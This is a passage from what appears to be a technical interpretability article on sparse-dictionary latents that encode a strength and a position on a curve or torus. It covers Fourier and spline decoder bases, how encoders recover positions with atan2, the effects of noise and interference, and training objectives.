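$$\tfrac{(1-s)^3}{6}, \quad \tfrac{3s^3-6s^2+4}{6}, \quad \tfrac{-3s^3+3s^2+3s+1}{6}, \quad \tfrac{s^3}{6}.$$

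The weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so each point on the curve is a weighted average of four neighbouring rows of $B$. At the start of a piece, the weights are $\tfrac16$, $\tfrac23$, $\tfrac16$ and 0. The rows therefore act as control points, which the curve bends towards but does not usually pass through. The whole interval needs $K+3$ functions. With at least four pieces, no row of $B$ affects both $g(0)$ and $g(1)$, so the two ends of the curve can move independently.

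Reusing the first three rows of $B$ for the last three functions makes the spline periodic. The ends of the curve then meet as smoothly as neighboring pieces do, and $K$ pieces need only $K$ functions.

A spline decoder resembles a set of flat latents that tile the curve. Within one piece, its output equals that of four neighbouring flat latents whose strengths are $a$ times the four weights. Flat latents could take any four strengths, but the spline decoder allows only the combinations that one strength and one position can produce.

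### Two positions on a torus

A torus combines two circles, so a latent on a torus outputs two positions, $t$ and $s$. The basis contains every product of a basis function of $t$ and a basis function of $s$, which makes $(2H+1)^2$ functions with $H$ harmonics per circle. That is 9 functions for one harmonic and 49 for three. gam builds its torus latents this way for any number of circles, and three circles with three harmonics each give 343 functions.

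The products are expensive, but leaving them out changes what the latent can represent. A basis with only the separate functions of $t$ and of $s$ gives $g(t,s) = c + g_1(t) + g_2(s)$, which is the output of two circle latents that always have the same strength. It cannot produce the familiar doughnut surface, one of the shapes in the synthetic tests of Fel and colleagues:

$$\big((R + r\cos\phi)\cos\theta,\ (R + r\cos\phi)\sin\theta,\ r\sin\phi\big).$$

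The products $\cos\phi\cos\theta$ and $\cos\phi\sin\theta$ make the distance from the central axis depend on $\phi$. With one harmonic per circle, the product basis represents this surface exactly, using five of its nine functions.

The two axes can also have different bases. The documentation for the curve-fitting package gamfit, *Manifold and geometric smooths*, describes fitting a Möbius strip with a surface that is periodic along one axis and open along the other. The periodic axis covers two full turns because a path around the strip returns to its starting side only after two turns.

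### How the bases compare

| Basis | Functions | Decoder numbers at $d=4{,}096$ | Closes | Effect of changing one row of $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, 3 harmonics | 7 | 28,672 | always | whole curve |
| Periodic cubic spline, 7 pieces | 7 | 28,672 | always | 4 pieces |
| Open cubic spline, 7 pieces | 10 | 40,960 | only if $B$ happens to make it | up to 4 pieces |
| Torus, 3 harmonics per circle | 49 | 200,704 | always, both ways | whole surface |

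These properties follow from the formulas, so they hold for any trained latent with the same basis. With the same number of functions, a Fourier basis fits regular ripples better than a spline does, but a spline is better for a bend in one place. For example, a Fourier basis with 11 functions reproduces the fifth harmonic of a closed curve exactly, whereas a periodic cubic spline with 11 pieces misses 19% of that harmonic's variance. The spline needs about 15 pieces to reduce the loss to 0.4%.

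A Fourier basis fits abrupt changes poorly. It treats $t=0$ and $t=1$ as the same point, so when $t$ runs steadily along a straight segment, the target jumps from the far end back to the near end. Three harmonics miss 17% of the segment's variance. Adding more reduces the average error, but the fitted curve still overshoots by about 9% of the jump on each side. Engineers call the ripples near the jump ringing, a term Gurnee and colleagues also use for character counts. An open spline fits the segment exactly.

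A trained latent could avoid the jump by having every row except $c$ and $v_1$ equal to zero. The curve is then $c + \cos(2\pi t)\,v_1$, which runs along the segment and back. This reproduces the segment perfectly, but the positions $t$ and $1-t$ give the same vector. A low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that each point on the curve has a single position.

### The week with one harmonic and with two

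For the days of the week, the simplest decoder puts day $j$ at $t = j/7$, with Monday as day 0, and uses one harmonic without a constant. If $v_1$ and $u_1$ are perpendicular and have length 1, then in the plane they span Monday is at $(1, 0)$ and Tuesday is at

$$\big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi}{7}\big) = (0.623,\ 0.782).$$

A second harmonic of weight 0.5 adds two more coordinates, $0.5\cos(4\pi j/7)$ and $0.5\sin(4\pi j/7)$, in a plane perpendicular to the first. Monday becomes $(1,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ 0)$ and Tuesday becomes $(0.623,\ 0.782,\ -0.111,\ 0.487)$. Every day's vector now has length 1.118 instead of 1. The distances change unevenly:

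| Days apart | Distance, one harmonic | Distance, two harmonics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.868 | 1.168 |
| 2 | 1.564 | 1.843 |
| 3 | 1.950 | 1.998 |

The second harmonic puts neighbouring days 35% further apart but barely changes the distance between days on opposite sides of the week. If all the vectors were rescaled back to length 1, neighbours would be 1.045 apart and opposite days 1.787 apart, so the second harmonic mainly helps separate days that are easy to confuse.

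The decoder also gives a vector for every time between two days. Halfway from Monday to Tuesday, at $t = 1/14$, the second version gives $(0.901,\ 0.434,\ 0.312,\ 0.391)$, which still has length 1.118. The midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Tuesday is $(0.812,\ 0.391,\ 0.194,\ 0.244)$, with length 0.953. An experiment could check whether a network places "midnight on Monday" nearer the first vector or the second.

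### Any seven points fit a closed curve

Seven averages, one per weekday, are not enough to show that the days form a circle. With three harmonics and a constant, the decoder has seven basis functions. Let $F$ be the $7 \times 7$ matrix whose row for day $j$ is $\Phi(j/7)$, and let $X$ be the $7 \times d$ matrix of weekday averages. The curve passes through every average if $FB = X$. The columns of $F$ are perpendicular to one another and none of them is zero, so $F$ has an inverse and $B = F^{-1}X$ is always a solution. Written out, it is

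$$c = \tfrac17 \sum_j x_j, \qquad u_h = \tfrac27 \sum_j \sin\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi h j}{7}\big)\, x_j, \qquad v_h = \tfrac27 \sum_j \cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi h j}{7}\big)\, x_j .$$

This argument holds whatever the $x_j$ are. A closed curve of this kind can pass exactly through the averages for seven kinds of fruit, in any order. In 4,096 dimensions, seven averages contain 28,672 numbers, the same number as $B$. The positions need not be evenly spaced, since the same basis can pass through any seven vectors at any seven distinct positions. A large sample doesn't help if all its tokens lie in seven clusters, because the curve still only has to reach seven places.

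Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted cubic splines to averages from Llama 3.1 8B, using closed curves for weekdays and months and open ones for letters and ages. They fitted each curve after the fact using known labels, so these are decoder curves without a trained dictionary. The curves pass through the averages by construction, so zero error there is no evidence about the shape. The evidence for the shape comes from interventions at points between the averages.

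A decoder with fewer than three harmonics can fail to fit seven points. After subtracting the mean, seven points can vary in six independent ways, and each harmonic accounts for two of them. For seven random points, one harmonic therefore explains a third of the variance on average, two explain two thirds and three explain all of it. A one-harmonic fit to the weekdays is informative only to the extent that it explains more than a third of the variance.

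One could also fit one harmonic to the days in every circular order and check whether the calendar order fits best. Seven points have 360 circular orders, ignoring starting point and direction. If the points were random, each order would be equally likely to fit best, so the calendar order would do so by chance only once in 360 times. This tests only the order, so a network could pass without representing anything between the days.

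Between the averages, the choice of basis decides where the curve goes. Suppose someone moves Monday's average by one unit and refits, leaving the other six days where they were. Halfway between other days, the refitted curve moves by these amounts, where a minus sign means the opposite direction:

| Halfway between | Fourier, 3 harmonics | Periodic cubic spline, 7 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 0.642 | 0.601 |
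| Tuesday and Wednesday | −0.229 | −0.128 |
| Wednesday and Thursday | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.143 | −0.018 |

The Fourier curve and the spline both fit all seven days exactly, but an error in Monday's average shifts the Fourier curve on the far side of the week by 14% of the error's size, and the spline by under 2%. A decoder therefore needs either data from between the days or a limit on its flexibility, such as few harmonics or a penalty on bending.

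### What varying the strength adds

So far the strength has been fixed at 1. When it varies, the latent can produce every vector $a\,g(t)$ with $a \ge 0$, which is the curve and all its scaled copies. The shape of the curve determines whether this set differs from what a subspace latent can produce.

With a single harmonic and no constant, there is no difference. The contribution is

$$a\,g(t) = a\cos(2\pi t)\,v_1 + a\sin(2\pi t)\,u_1 = z_1 v_1 + z_2 u_1,$$

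with $z_1 = a\cos 2\pi t$ and $z_2 = a\sin 2\pi t$. Strength and position are then just the radius and angle of the pair $(z_1, z_2)$, so the latent fills the whole plane of $v_1$ and $u_1$, as a two-dimensional block does with the same $2d$ decoder numbers. This is true for an ellipse too, as long as the two directions are independent. No comparison of best possible reconstructions could tell the two designs apart. It also means that such a latent can fit two unrelated features in a plane as well as it fits a circle.

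A constant can change this, depending on its direction. If $c$ lies in the same plane as the circle and is shorter than the radius, the origin is still inside the circle and the latent can still produce every vector in the plane. If $c$ is longer than the radius, the origin is outside the circle and the latent can produce only the vectors in a wedge. With $c$ twice the radius, the wedge extends 30° to either side of $c$. A ray inside the wedge crosses the circle twice, so two combinations of strength and position produce each vector there.

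If $c$ is perpendicular to the plane, the contributions form a cone. For a circle of radius 1 and an offset of length $\kappa$, they satisfy

$$z_1^2 + z_2^2 = z_3^2/\kappa^2, \qquad z_3 \ge 0,$$

where $z_3$ is the coordinate along the offset. No plane contains this surface. With positions spread evenly round the circle, the best two-dimensional block misses a share $\kappa^2/(1+\kappa^2)$ of the squared length of the contributions when $\kappa^2$ is at most $\tfrac12$, and $\tfrac12/(1+\kappa^2)$ when it is larger. The loss is 20% for $\kappa = 0.5$ and reaches its maximum of one third at $\kappa \approx 0.71$.

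Further harmonics have a similar effect. The week with a second harmonic of weight 0.5 spans four dimensions, and its scaled copies form a curved two-dimensional surface inside them. The best plane keeps the first harmonic and misses the second, which is again 20% of the total. A four-dimensional block captures the whole surface, but it can also produce any other vector in those four dimensions.

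That freedom also makes the block pass on more noise. If the activation vector contains random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, a four-dimensional block passes on $4\sigma^2$ of it. A coordinate latent passes on about $2\sigma^2$ if the noise is small and the encoder finds the nearest point on the surface, because only noise along the surface can change the strength or the position. For a curve with three harmonics and a constant, the block passes on $7\sigma^2$ and the coordinate latent still passes on about $2\sigma^2$. These figures are calculated for an ideal encoder and assume that the real feature keeps its shape as it gets stronger. If the second harmonic faded at low strength, the points would leave the cone and only the block could reconstruct them accurately.

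### Higher harmonics in a trained network

How much a coordinate latent can gain therefore depends on whether real features have offsets or higher harmonics. The most detailed evidence comes from the curve-orientation block in InceptionV1, whose second and third harmonics were far above a noise control. Fel and colleagues applied the same analysis to the network's response before it passed through the block.

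| Share of variance in harmonic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Block's output | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Control: first harmonic plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The control is necessary because enough harmonics can describe any response to orientation, even pure noise. Fel and colleagues kept the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced the rest (56% of the variance) with random noise of the same size, and passed the result through the same block. The noise spread over all frequencies, which left almost nothing in any single higher harmonic. The block also returned a pure first harmonic when they gave it one, so it does not create the higher harmonics. These come from the network's response, and they make up a smaller share of the block's output than of the response.

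A point that moves around a plain circle at an uneven speed as orientation changes also has higher harmonics, but they lie in the same plane as the first. Fel and colleagues found that the curve winds exactly twice in the plane of the second harmonic and exactly three times in that of the third, which would not happen if the much larger first harmonic shared those planes. This suggests that the curve bends through extra dimensions.

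The second harmonic has the same value for a curve and that curve turned by 180°, so it represents orientation without direction. Researchers had already noticed that the responses of some curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 repeat every 180°. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the neurons reading from the second harmonic.

A coordinate latent whose position equals the orientation would miss 41% of the variance of the block's output with one harmonic, 23% with two, 11% with three and 4% with four. A two-dimensional block would also miss 41%. These percentages are calculated from the table because Fel and colleagues trained a subspace latent and did not fit a coordinate latent to the same data.

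Language models show signs of the same thing. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) describes the representations of weekdays and months as circles and saddles, and derives both from Fourier modes. The rim of such a saddle is a circle whose height rises and falls twice per turn, which is a first harmonic plus the cosine term of a second harmonic. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku also ripples through about six dimensions. For such features, a single centred harmonic would lose part of the signal, and a two-dimensional block would lose just as much.

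## How the encoder finds the position

The encoder of a coordinate latent must determine from the activation vector whether the latent is active, how strongly, and at what position on its curve. A flat latent gets the first two from one linear readout. If the curve is a circle, two linear readouts are enough to determine all three.

### Two readouts, a length and an angle

Take a decoder curve with one harmonic and no constant, $g(t) = \cos(2\pi t)\,v + \sin(2\pi t)\,u$, where $v$ and $u$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The simplest encoder has four steps:

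1. Subtract the shared offset and compute two linear readouts, $p = e_p \cdot (x-b)$ and $q = e_q \cdot (x-b)$. If nothing else in $x$ overlaps with the plane, $e_p = v$ and $e_q = u$ are the right weights.
2. Compute the length $r = \sqrt{p^2+q^2}$.
3. Compute the position $t = \mathrm{atan2}(q,p)/2\pi$, wrapped into the range from 0 to 1. The function atan2 is an arctangent that uses the signs of both numbers. An ordinary arctangent of $q/p$ cannot tell opposite points on the circle apart.
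4. Keep the latent if $r$ exceeds a threshold, or if $r$ is among the $k$ largest lengths in the dictionary. The strength $a$ is then $r$. Otherwise it is zero.

If $x - b$ is Tuesday at strength 5, the readouts are $p = 3.12$ and $q = 3.91$. The vector $(p, q)$ has length 5 and angle 51.4°, so $t = 0.143$, or one seventh of a turn.

The gate has to act on the length because a ReLU on each readout would preserve only the quarter of the circle where both are positive. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) showed that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space that excludes the origin contains less than half of any circle centred there, so no such latent can be active for every weekday and inactive when there is none. A threshold on $r$ makes the latent active for every vector whose part in the plane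 is long enough.

This gate lets through more noise than a flat latent's. Suppose the feature is absent and each readout has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A flat latent with a threshold of 1.5 then fires by mistake 0.13% of the time. The length exceeds 1.5 in 1.1% of cases, about eight times as often, because noise in any direction of the plane increases it. Raising the threshold to 1.8 brings the rate down to about the flat latent's level.

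### Near zero strength

When $p$ and $q$ are both zero, the point has no angle, and close to zero the angle is unstable. A sideways change of 0.1 in the readouts changes the angle by 1.1° when $r = 5$ and by 45° when $r = 0.1$.

van Hulst, Tomczak and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology*, use the same angle formula and dismiss the problem, since a network practically never outputs exactly zero. That is reasonable for their data, in which every input has an angle. In a sparse dictionary, most tokens do not mention a weekday, so the readouts of a weekday latent lie near the origin most of the time. The gate makes this harmless by setting the strength to zero, and the position of an inactive latent should simply be discarded.

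The reconstruction stays stable even without a gate, because a one-harmonic latent contributes $p\,v + q\,u$ and the unstable angle cancels out. For harmonic $h$ with vectors of length 1, a small change in the readouts changes the contribution by at most $h$ times as much. This holds only because the same two numbers give both the strength and the position. If a separate readout set the strength, a latent could have strength 5 while $p$ and $q$ were both near 0.1, and a little noise could rotate a large vector far around the circle.

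### Why one number is not enough

An encoder could use less computation by taking one linear readout $s$ and setting $t = s \bmod 1$. On a plain circle, however, a linear readout rises over one half and falls over the other. If it peaks at Monday, then Tuesday and Sunday have the same $s$ and therefore the same $t$, as do Wednesday and Saturday.

A nonlinear encoder can give different points different positions on most of the circle but not everywhere, because every continuous function from a circle to an interval gives some different points the same value. Somewhere on the circle the output has to return from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and inputs in that stretch get positions that belong to points all over the circle. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) analyses an autoencoder that encodes each point on a circle as one number. The analysis suggests that the encoder's gradient vanishes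 near that stretch once training has reached a minimum, so further training would not fix the problem.

Wrapping the position adds another jump. With a periodic decoder this does not affect the reconstruction, because $t = 0.999$ and $t = 0.001$ give almost the same vector. But any training rule that compares positions directly measures a difference of 0.998 instead of 0.002 and pushes the position the long way round. The reconstruction also jumps if the decoder is an open spline or the wrap has the wrong period. According to a comment in the source code of *gam 0.2.3* on docs.rs, wrapping its positions at $2\pi$ instead of 1 would give the optimiser "a discontinuous landscape". Since $2\pi \approx 6.283$, each wrap would shift the point by 0.283 of a turn, or 102°.

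The usual remedy is to predict a point $(p, q)$ in the plane and divide it by its length $r$, which gives $\cos 2\pi t = p/r$ and $\sin 2\pi t = q/r$. Both change smoothly all the way round. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, gave this as their simplest example of a continuous representation. They ran their tests on rotations in three dimensions, where autoencoders with discontinuous representations had average errors up to 6 to 14 times as high as those with continuous ones. Some angles were still wrong by more than 170° after training. This supports the general principle that continuous representations are easier to learn, although the break in a single angle is a simpler case.

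A Fourier decoder can compute its harmonics from $p$, $q$ and $r$ without finding the angle, since $\cos 4\pi t = (p^2-q^2)/r^2$ and $\sin 4\pi t = 2pq/r^2$, and similar formulas give the higher harmonics. The encoder needs to compute $t$ only for a spline decoder or for a person reading the result.

Some angle predictors skip the division. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) instead adds a small penalty, $0.01\,(\|v\|-1)^2$, that pushes the predicted point $v$ towards length 1. This penalty would be a mistake in a coordinate latent, where the length has to be free to represent the strength.

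For other shapes, the position must also depend on the direction of the readouts and the strength on their size. Suppose an interval latent has the straight curve $g(t) = c + t\,w$, with $c$ and $w$ perpendicular and of length 1. At strength $a$, the readouts along $c$ and $w$ are $a$ and $at$, so the position is the second divided by the first. If the encoder instead passed the second readout through a squashing function, the computed position would change as the feature got stronger.

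A torus latent can use four readouts, one pair for each angle. Bhalla and colleagues likewise count four dimensions for a torus in their synthetic test. Each pair has its own length, but the latent has only one strength, so an angle can be unreliable even in a strongly active latent if its pair is short.

#### Readouts that go round the wrong number of times

Normalising does not guarantee that the encoder learns the circle correctly. In *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (2023), Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues trained autoencoders on images of an L-shaped block at every rotation. The encoder was a neural network with two outputs, which they normalised to a point on the circle. In two of the three training runs they show, the outputs traced a figure eight as the block turned. The crossing lay near the origin, so after normalising, half the rotations landed on an arc at the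 top of the circle and half on an arc at the bottom, with jumps between them.

Small training steps cannot easily undo this. The four ends of the two arcs have a fixed order around the circle, and changing it would require pushing one arc through the other, which raises the error on the way. The winding number, which is the number of times the outputs circle the origin during one full rotation, is similarly hard to change. It has to be 1 or $-1$, and it can change only if the path of the outputs crosses the origin. Esmaeili and colleagues also found that the outputs grow during training, which makes a crossing less likely. They grow because the loss depends only on the direction of the output, so each step is at right angles to the output and makes it slightly longer.

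A coordinate latent with linear readouts is partly safe from these failures. A linear map turns a plain circle into an ellipse, which cannot cross itself. The winding number is right as long as the origin lies inside the ellipse, and the growth should stop because the length now affects the reconstruction. Higher harmonics bring the problem back. If one readout picks up $\sin 2\pi t$ and the other $\sin 4\pi t$ from the second harmonic, they trace a figure eight. If both readouts come from the second harmonic, the winding number is 2, and the readouts are the same at $t$ and $t + \tfrac12$.

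### How interference moves the position

Other active latents change the readouts unless their vectors are perpendicular to $e_p$ and $e_q$. Suppose a feature has strength $a$ and each readout has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Noise along the radius changes the strength, and noise at right angles to it changes the angle by about $\sigma/a$ radians. MRI scanners compute a phase from two noisy channels in the same way. *Susceptibility artefact correction using dynamic graph cuts* gives the same approximation for a strong signal, and a uniform distribution over angles when there is no signal.

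Noise of 0.5 is plausible. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by $1/64$, so forty other latents at strength 5 would add noise of about $\sqrt{40} \times 5/64 = 0.49$ to each readout. Evenly spaced weekdays are 51° apart and months 30°, so an error of more than half the spacing (26° or 15°) gives the wrong day or month.

| Strength, with noise 0.5 | Angle error $\sigma/a$ | Wrong weekday | Wrong month |
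|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7° | about 1 in 70,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 14° | 8% | 30% |
| 1 | 29° | 38% | 60% |

These numbers are calculated for Gaussian noise and a one-harmonic latent, not measured on trained latents. The approximation is already somewhat inaccurate at strength 1, where the exact standard deviation is 35°, because some readings land on the far side of the circle. Positions from weak activations are therefore nearly useless for identifying the month, and plots of a trained latent's positions should leave them out.

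Real interference may also be less random than this. If a "weekend" latent overlaps with the weekday plane and is active whenever the text mentions Saturday, it shifts Saturday's position the same way every time. Averaging over many tokens would remove random noise but not this shift.

### Solving for the position on each input

Instead of computing the position in one pass, one can search for the point on the curve that fits best. Write $y$ for the part of $x - b$ that the latent should explain. For a given $t$, the best strength is

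$$a = \frac{\max(0,\ y\cdot g(t))}{\|g(t)\|^2},$$

so the best position is the one that maximises $y \cdot g(t)/\|g(t)\|$. For a plain circle, the answer is exactly $\mathrm{atan2}(u \cdot y,\ v\cdot y)$. The simple encoder with weights $v$ and $u$ is then already optimal, and a search gains nothing.

The search helps when the curve has more than one harmonic, because the two-readout encoder uses only the first. With a second harmonic of weight 0.5, the point on the curve moves $\sqrt2$ times as far for the same small change in position, so the same noise shifts the best-fitting position less. At strength 5 the error falls from 5.7° to 4.1°.

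More harmonics can also cause large mistakes. On the rippled curve described earlier, which goes round five times in one plane while it goes round once in another, $y \cdot g(t)$ has its highest peak at the true position and lower ones about a fifth of a turn to either side. A search that moves uphill can end at the wrong peak if it starts more than about 37° from the true position. Starting from a grid of positions solves this when the noise is low. But with noise of 0.5 and strength 1, the wrong peak on a given side is higher than the right one about one time in five. Errors around the right peak shrink to about 8°, but many readings are off by about 72°.

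Searching for the position need not take much computation. In 4,096 dimensions, a dictionary of 10,000 circle latents needs about 82 million multiplications per token for the two readouts. With seven basis functions, the full curve needs seven dot products for each latent, and scoring 64 grid positions then takes 448 more multiplications. If the simple encoder first narrows the dictionary to 50 candidates, searching all of their curves increases the number of multiplications by less than 2%.

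#### Several latents at once

A harder problem is that $y$ depends on what the other latents explain. Suppose one circle latent has a plane spanned by $u$ and $v$, and another has a plane spanned by $u'$ and $v'$. The two planes are perpendicular except that $v \cdot v' = 0.3$. Let the input be $5u + 5v'$, so the first latent's true angle, measured from $v$ towards $u$, is 90°. Its readouts are $u \cdot y = 5$ and $v \cdot y = 1.5$, which give an angle of 73° instead. Subtracting the other latent's contribution before reading the angle corrects the error, as does solving for both latents together.

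For flat latents, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity cannot always find the best code when the dictionary has more latents than dimensions and at least two can be active. The readouts of all $N$ latents come from only $M$ numbers, so they cannot vary independently. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best code, and it arises because the encoder applies one fast learned rule instead of solving each input separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap vanishes only if the encoder is expressive enough and training finds the right weights. On synthetic data with 16 sources in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time, O'Neill and colleagues found that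 encoders with an extra hidden layer predicted the true codes better than the standard encoder. On GPT-2, the features from these encoders were also more interpretable.

The proof does not cover the atan2 encoder, which combines two readouts nonlinearly, but that encoder fails on the two-circle example for the same reason. Once the active set is known, refining the answer jointly takes little compute. Twenty active circle latents have 40 unknowns, and one step of a standard least-squares solver takes about 4 million multiplications per token, a twentieth of what the encoder uses. Choosing the set is harder, because a wrong choice distorts every position. gam solves for the gates and positions of all latents on each input instead of using a one-pass encoder.

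A compromise is to let the fast encoder choose the active latents and initial positions, then take one or two joint steps. For ordinary SAEs, O'Neill and colleagues describe a similar scheme that keeps the trained decoder and replaces the encoder with a solver when the dictionary is used.

### Earlier autoencoders with circular positions

Two earlier designs compute positions the way the simple encoder does, but neither is a sparse dictionary. They represent one kind of object, every position is in use on every input, and no other features interfere.

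*Toroidal AutoEncoder* (Mikulski and Duda, 2019) trains an autoencoder on images of handwritten digits. The encoder outputs pairs of numbers, and atan2 turns each pair into an angle, so three pairs give a position on a three-dimensional torus. One penalty keeps each pair's radius near 1, using squared radii because the slope of the square root grows without bound near zero. A second penalty, the "spring loss", is the sum of the squared gaps between neighbouring angles in each batch. The gaps always sum to a full turn, so this penalty is smallest when the angles are evenly spread.

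Mikulski and Duda's decoder receives the original pairs rather than the angles, which are used only to shape the distribution. They tested the model by morphing one digit into another along different routes around the torus. They report no error figures or comparison with an ordinary autoencoder, and they acknowledge that gaps and correlations between the angles remained.

Van Hulst and colleagues tested variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over positions. Training penalises this distribution for differing from a fixed reference distribution. An ordinary VAE uses a bell-shaped reference, which pulls a ring of points towards its centre. Their VAEs use a uniform reference on a circle or interval, and the encoder normalises two outputs and applies atan2 to get each angle. They measured "geodesic stress", which compares distances between the learned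 positions with the true distances and is zero for a perfect match. In some runs they also supplied the correct positions for a set of inputs, called anchors.

| Data | Ordinary VAE | Matching shape | Matching shape and anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cylinder | 0.296 | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Synthetic torus | 0.394 | 0.250 | 0.231 |
| Synthetic Möbius strip | 0.327 | 0.294 | 0.067 |
| Rotated digits | 0.625 | 0.501 | 0.325 |
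| Shifted digits | 0.404 | 0.362 | 0.164 |

The column without anchors is the one that applies to a dictionary, because nobody supplies positions for an unknown feature. In that column, the matching shape reduced the stress by 72% on the cylinder but by only 20% and 10% on the two sets of digit images. Reconstruction error hardly changed on the digits, so a model can reconstruct its inputs well and still arrange the positions badly. On the Möbius strip, the version without anchors often stopped using the position across the strip, and its training reconstruction error was higher than the ordinary VAE's (0.167 against 0.117).

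## Training, and which strengths and positions are arbitrary

Training a coordinate latent needs loss terms that keep the curve simple and the positions in use, because good reconstruction does not guarantee sensible positions. It also needs a few conventions for what strength and position mean, because many different combinations of the two give exactly the same reconstruction.

### The objective, term by term

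Researchers have not settled on a standard objective for this design. A natural one, similar to what gam minimises, has four terms:

$$\frac1N\sum_i \|x_i-\hat x_i\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_1}{N}\sum_i n_i + \lambda_2 \sum_k \int_0^1 \|g_k''(t)\|^2\,dt + \lambda_3\sum_k R_k^2 .$$

The first is the reconstruction error over $N$ tokens, and $n_i$ is the number of latents active on token $i$. The third measures how sharply each decoder curve bends. In the fourth, $R_k$ is the length of the average of the points $(\cos 2\pi t, \sin 2\pi t)$ over the tokens on which latent $k$ is active. $R_k$ is 1 if all the positions coincide and 0 if they are spread evenly around the circle.

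**Reconstruction.** Without this term, the best dictionary outputs nothing at all.

**Sparsity.** Without a penalty on the number of active latents, 2,048 one-harmonic latents with independent planes could reconstruct every vector in 4,096 dimensions exactly, and their positions would be meaningless. Gradient descent can't minimize this number directly, so in practice training uses a Top-K rule or a smooth gate instead.

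An active coordinate latent counts as one unit but transmits at least two numbers. If 20 coordinate latents reconstruct better than 20 flat ones, part of the reason may be that they send 40 numbers. A comparison with 40 flat latents is fairer. Identifying 20 active units out of 10,000 takes about 205 bits, as it does for blocks. Identifying 40 out of 20,000 flat latents, which have as many decoder parameters as 10,000 one-harmonic latents, takes about 412. The coordinate latents therefore keep an advantage when both send 40 numbers, because identifying the active ones takes fewer bits. At the 5.7° error calculated earlier for strength 5, a position carries about 4 bits, whereas identifying one more latent takes about 10. gam has a module that scores dictionaries by description length at a fixed reconstruction error, which is a sensible way to make this comparison.

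**Smoothness.** For a Fourier curve, the bending integral is $\tfrac12\sum_h (2\pi h)^4(\|u_h\|^2+\|v_h\|^2)$. This term therefore penalizes a second harmonic 16 times as much as a first harmonic of the same size, and a third 81 times as much. Without it, a curve with many harmonics can fit noise and take any path between the values that occur in the data.

The right smoothing weight depends on how common the feature is. If the strengths are fixed at 1 and the positions are spread evenly, training multiplies harmonic $h$ by $1/(1+\mu h^4)$, where $\mu$ is the penalty's weight relative to how often the latent is active. With $\mu = 0.01$, the first three harmonics keep 99%, 86% and 55% of their size. With the same weight, a feature that is 100 times rarer has $\mu = 1$, and its harmonics keep 50%, 6% and 1%. A shared weight would therefore turn the curves of rare features into plain ellipses,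 whatever their shape in the network. Version 0.3.65 of gam shared one smoothing weight among all its curves. Multiplying each latent's penalty by the fraction of tokens on which it is active would remove the effect.

**Spread of positions.** Without this term, a latent could give every token nearly the same position. The weight $\lambda_3$ should be small, because real features are not evenly spread. If Monday is twice as common as each other day, $R^2$ is 0.016, but a feature that occupies half of its circle has $R^2 = 0.41$. A heavy penalty would push that feature's positions into the empty half. The term also cannot make positions informative, since random positions are evenly spread too.

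### Strength against length

For any positive function $c(t)$,

$$a\,g(t) = \frac{a}{c(t)}\cdot c(t)\,g(t),$$

so a latent can make its curve longer at some positions and reduce the strength there to match. In a flat latent this freedom is a single number. Here it is a different number at every position.

The curve $g(t) = (0.5 + \cos 2\pi t,\ \sin 2\pi t)$ is a circle whose centre lies half a radius from the origin. With Monday at $t=0$ and Thursday at $t=3/7$, the vector $g(t)$ has length 1.5 for Monday and 0.59 for Thursday. If the network represents both days with vectors of length 3, the strengths are 2.0 for Monday and 5.1 for Thursday. A strength threshold of 2.5 would then keep every Thursday and drop every Monday.

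This freedom to rescale also distorts the penalties. Doubling every strength and halving the curve leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but it cuts the bending integral to a quarter and doubles a penalty on the sum of strengths. The usual fix is to scale each point on the curve to unit length, $\hat g(t) = g(t)/\|g(t)\|$, so that the strength equals the length of the latent's contribution. Modell and colleagues use the same convention.

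Dividing each point on a curve by its length fails if the curve passes through the origin. The straight segment $g(t) = (2t-1)\,w$ reduces to two points, $w$ and $-w$, and the distance along the segment becomes strength. An interval latent for such a feature needs either an offset or no unit-length constraint.

### Stretching, rotating and reversing the positions

A one-harmonic latent can trade strength and position together. Start with the idealised week, in which $v_1$ and $u_1$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and every day has strength 1. Then double $u_1$. The latent can still produce every day's vector exactly, with these strengths and positions:

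| Day | Strength, original | Position, original | Strength, $u_1$ doubled | Position, $u_1$ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.143 | 0.736 | 0.089 |
| Wednesday | 1 | 0.286 | 0.536 | 0.318 |
| Thursday | 1 | 0.429 | 0.927 | 0.462 |
| Friday | 1 | 0.571 | 0.927 | 0.538 |

In the altered version, Tuesday and Wednesday are three times as far apart as Thursday and Friday, and Wednesday looks half as strong as Monday. Both versions give the same reconstructions, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them. Requiring the curve's vector at every position to have length 1 rules out the altered version, because a single harmonic can have constant length only if $v_1$ and $u_1$ are perpendicular and equally long.

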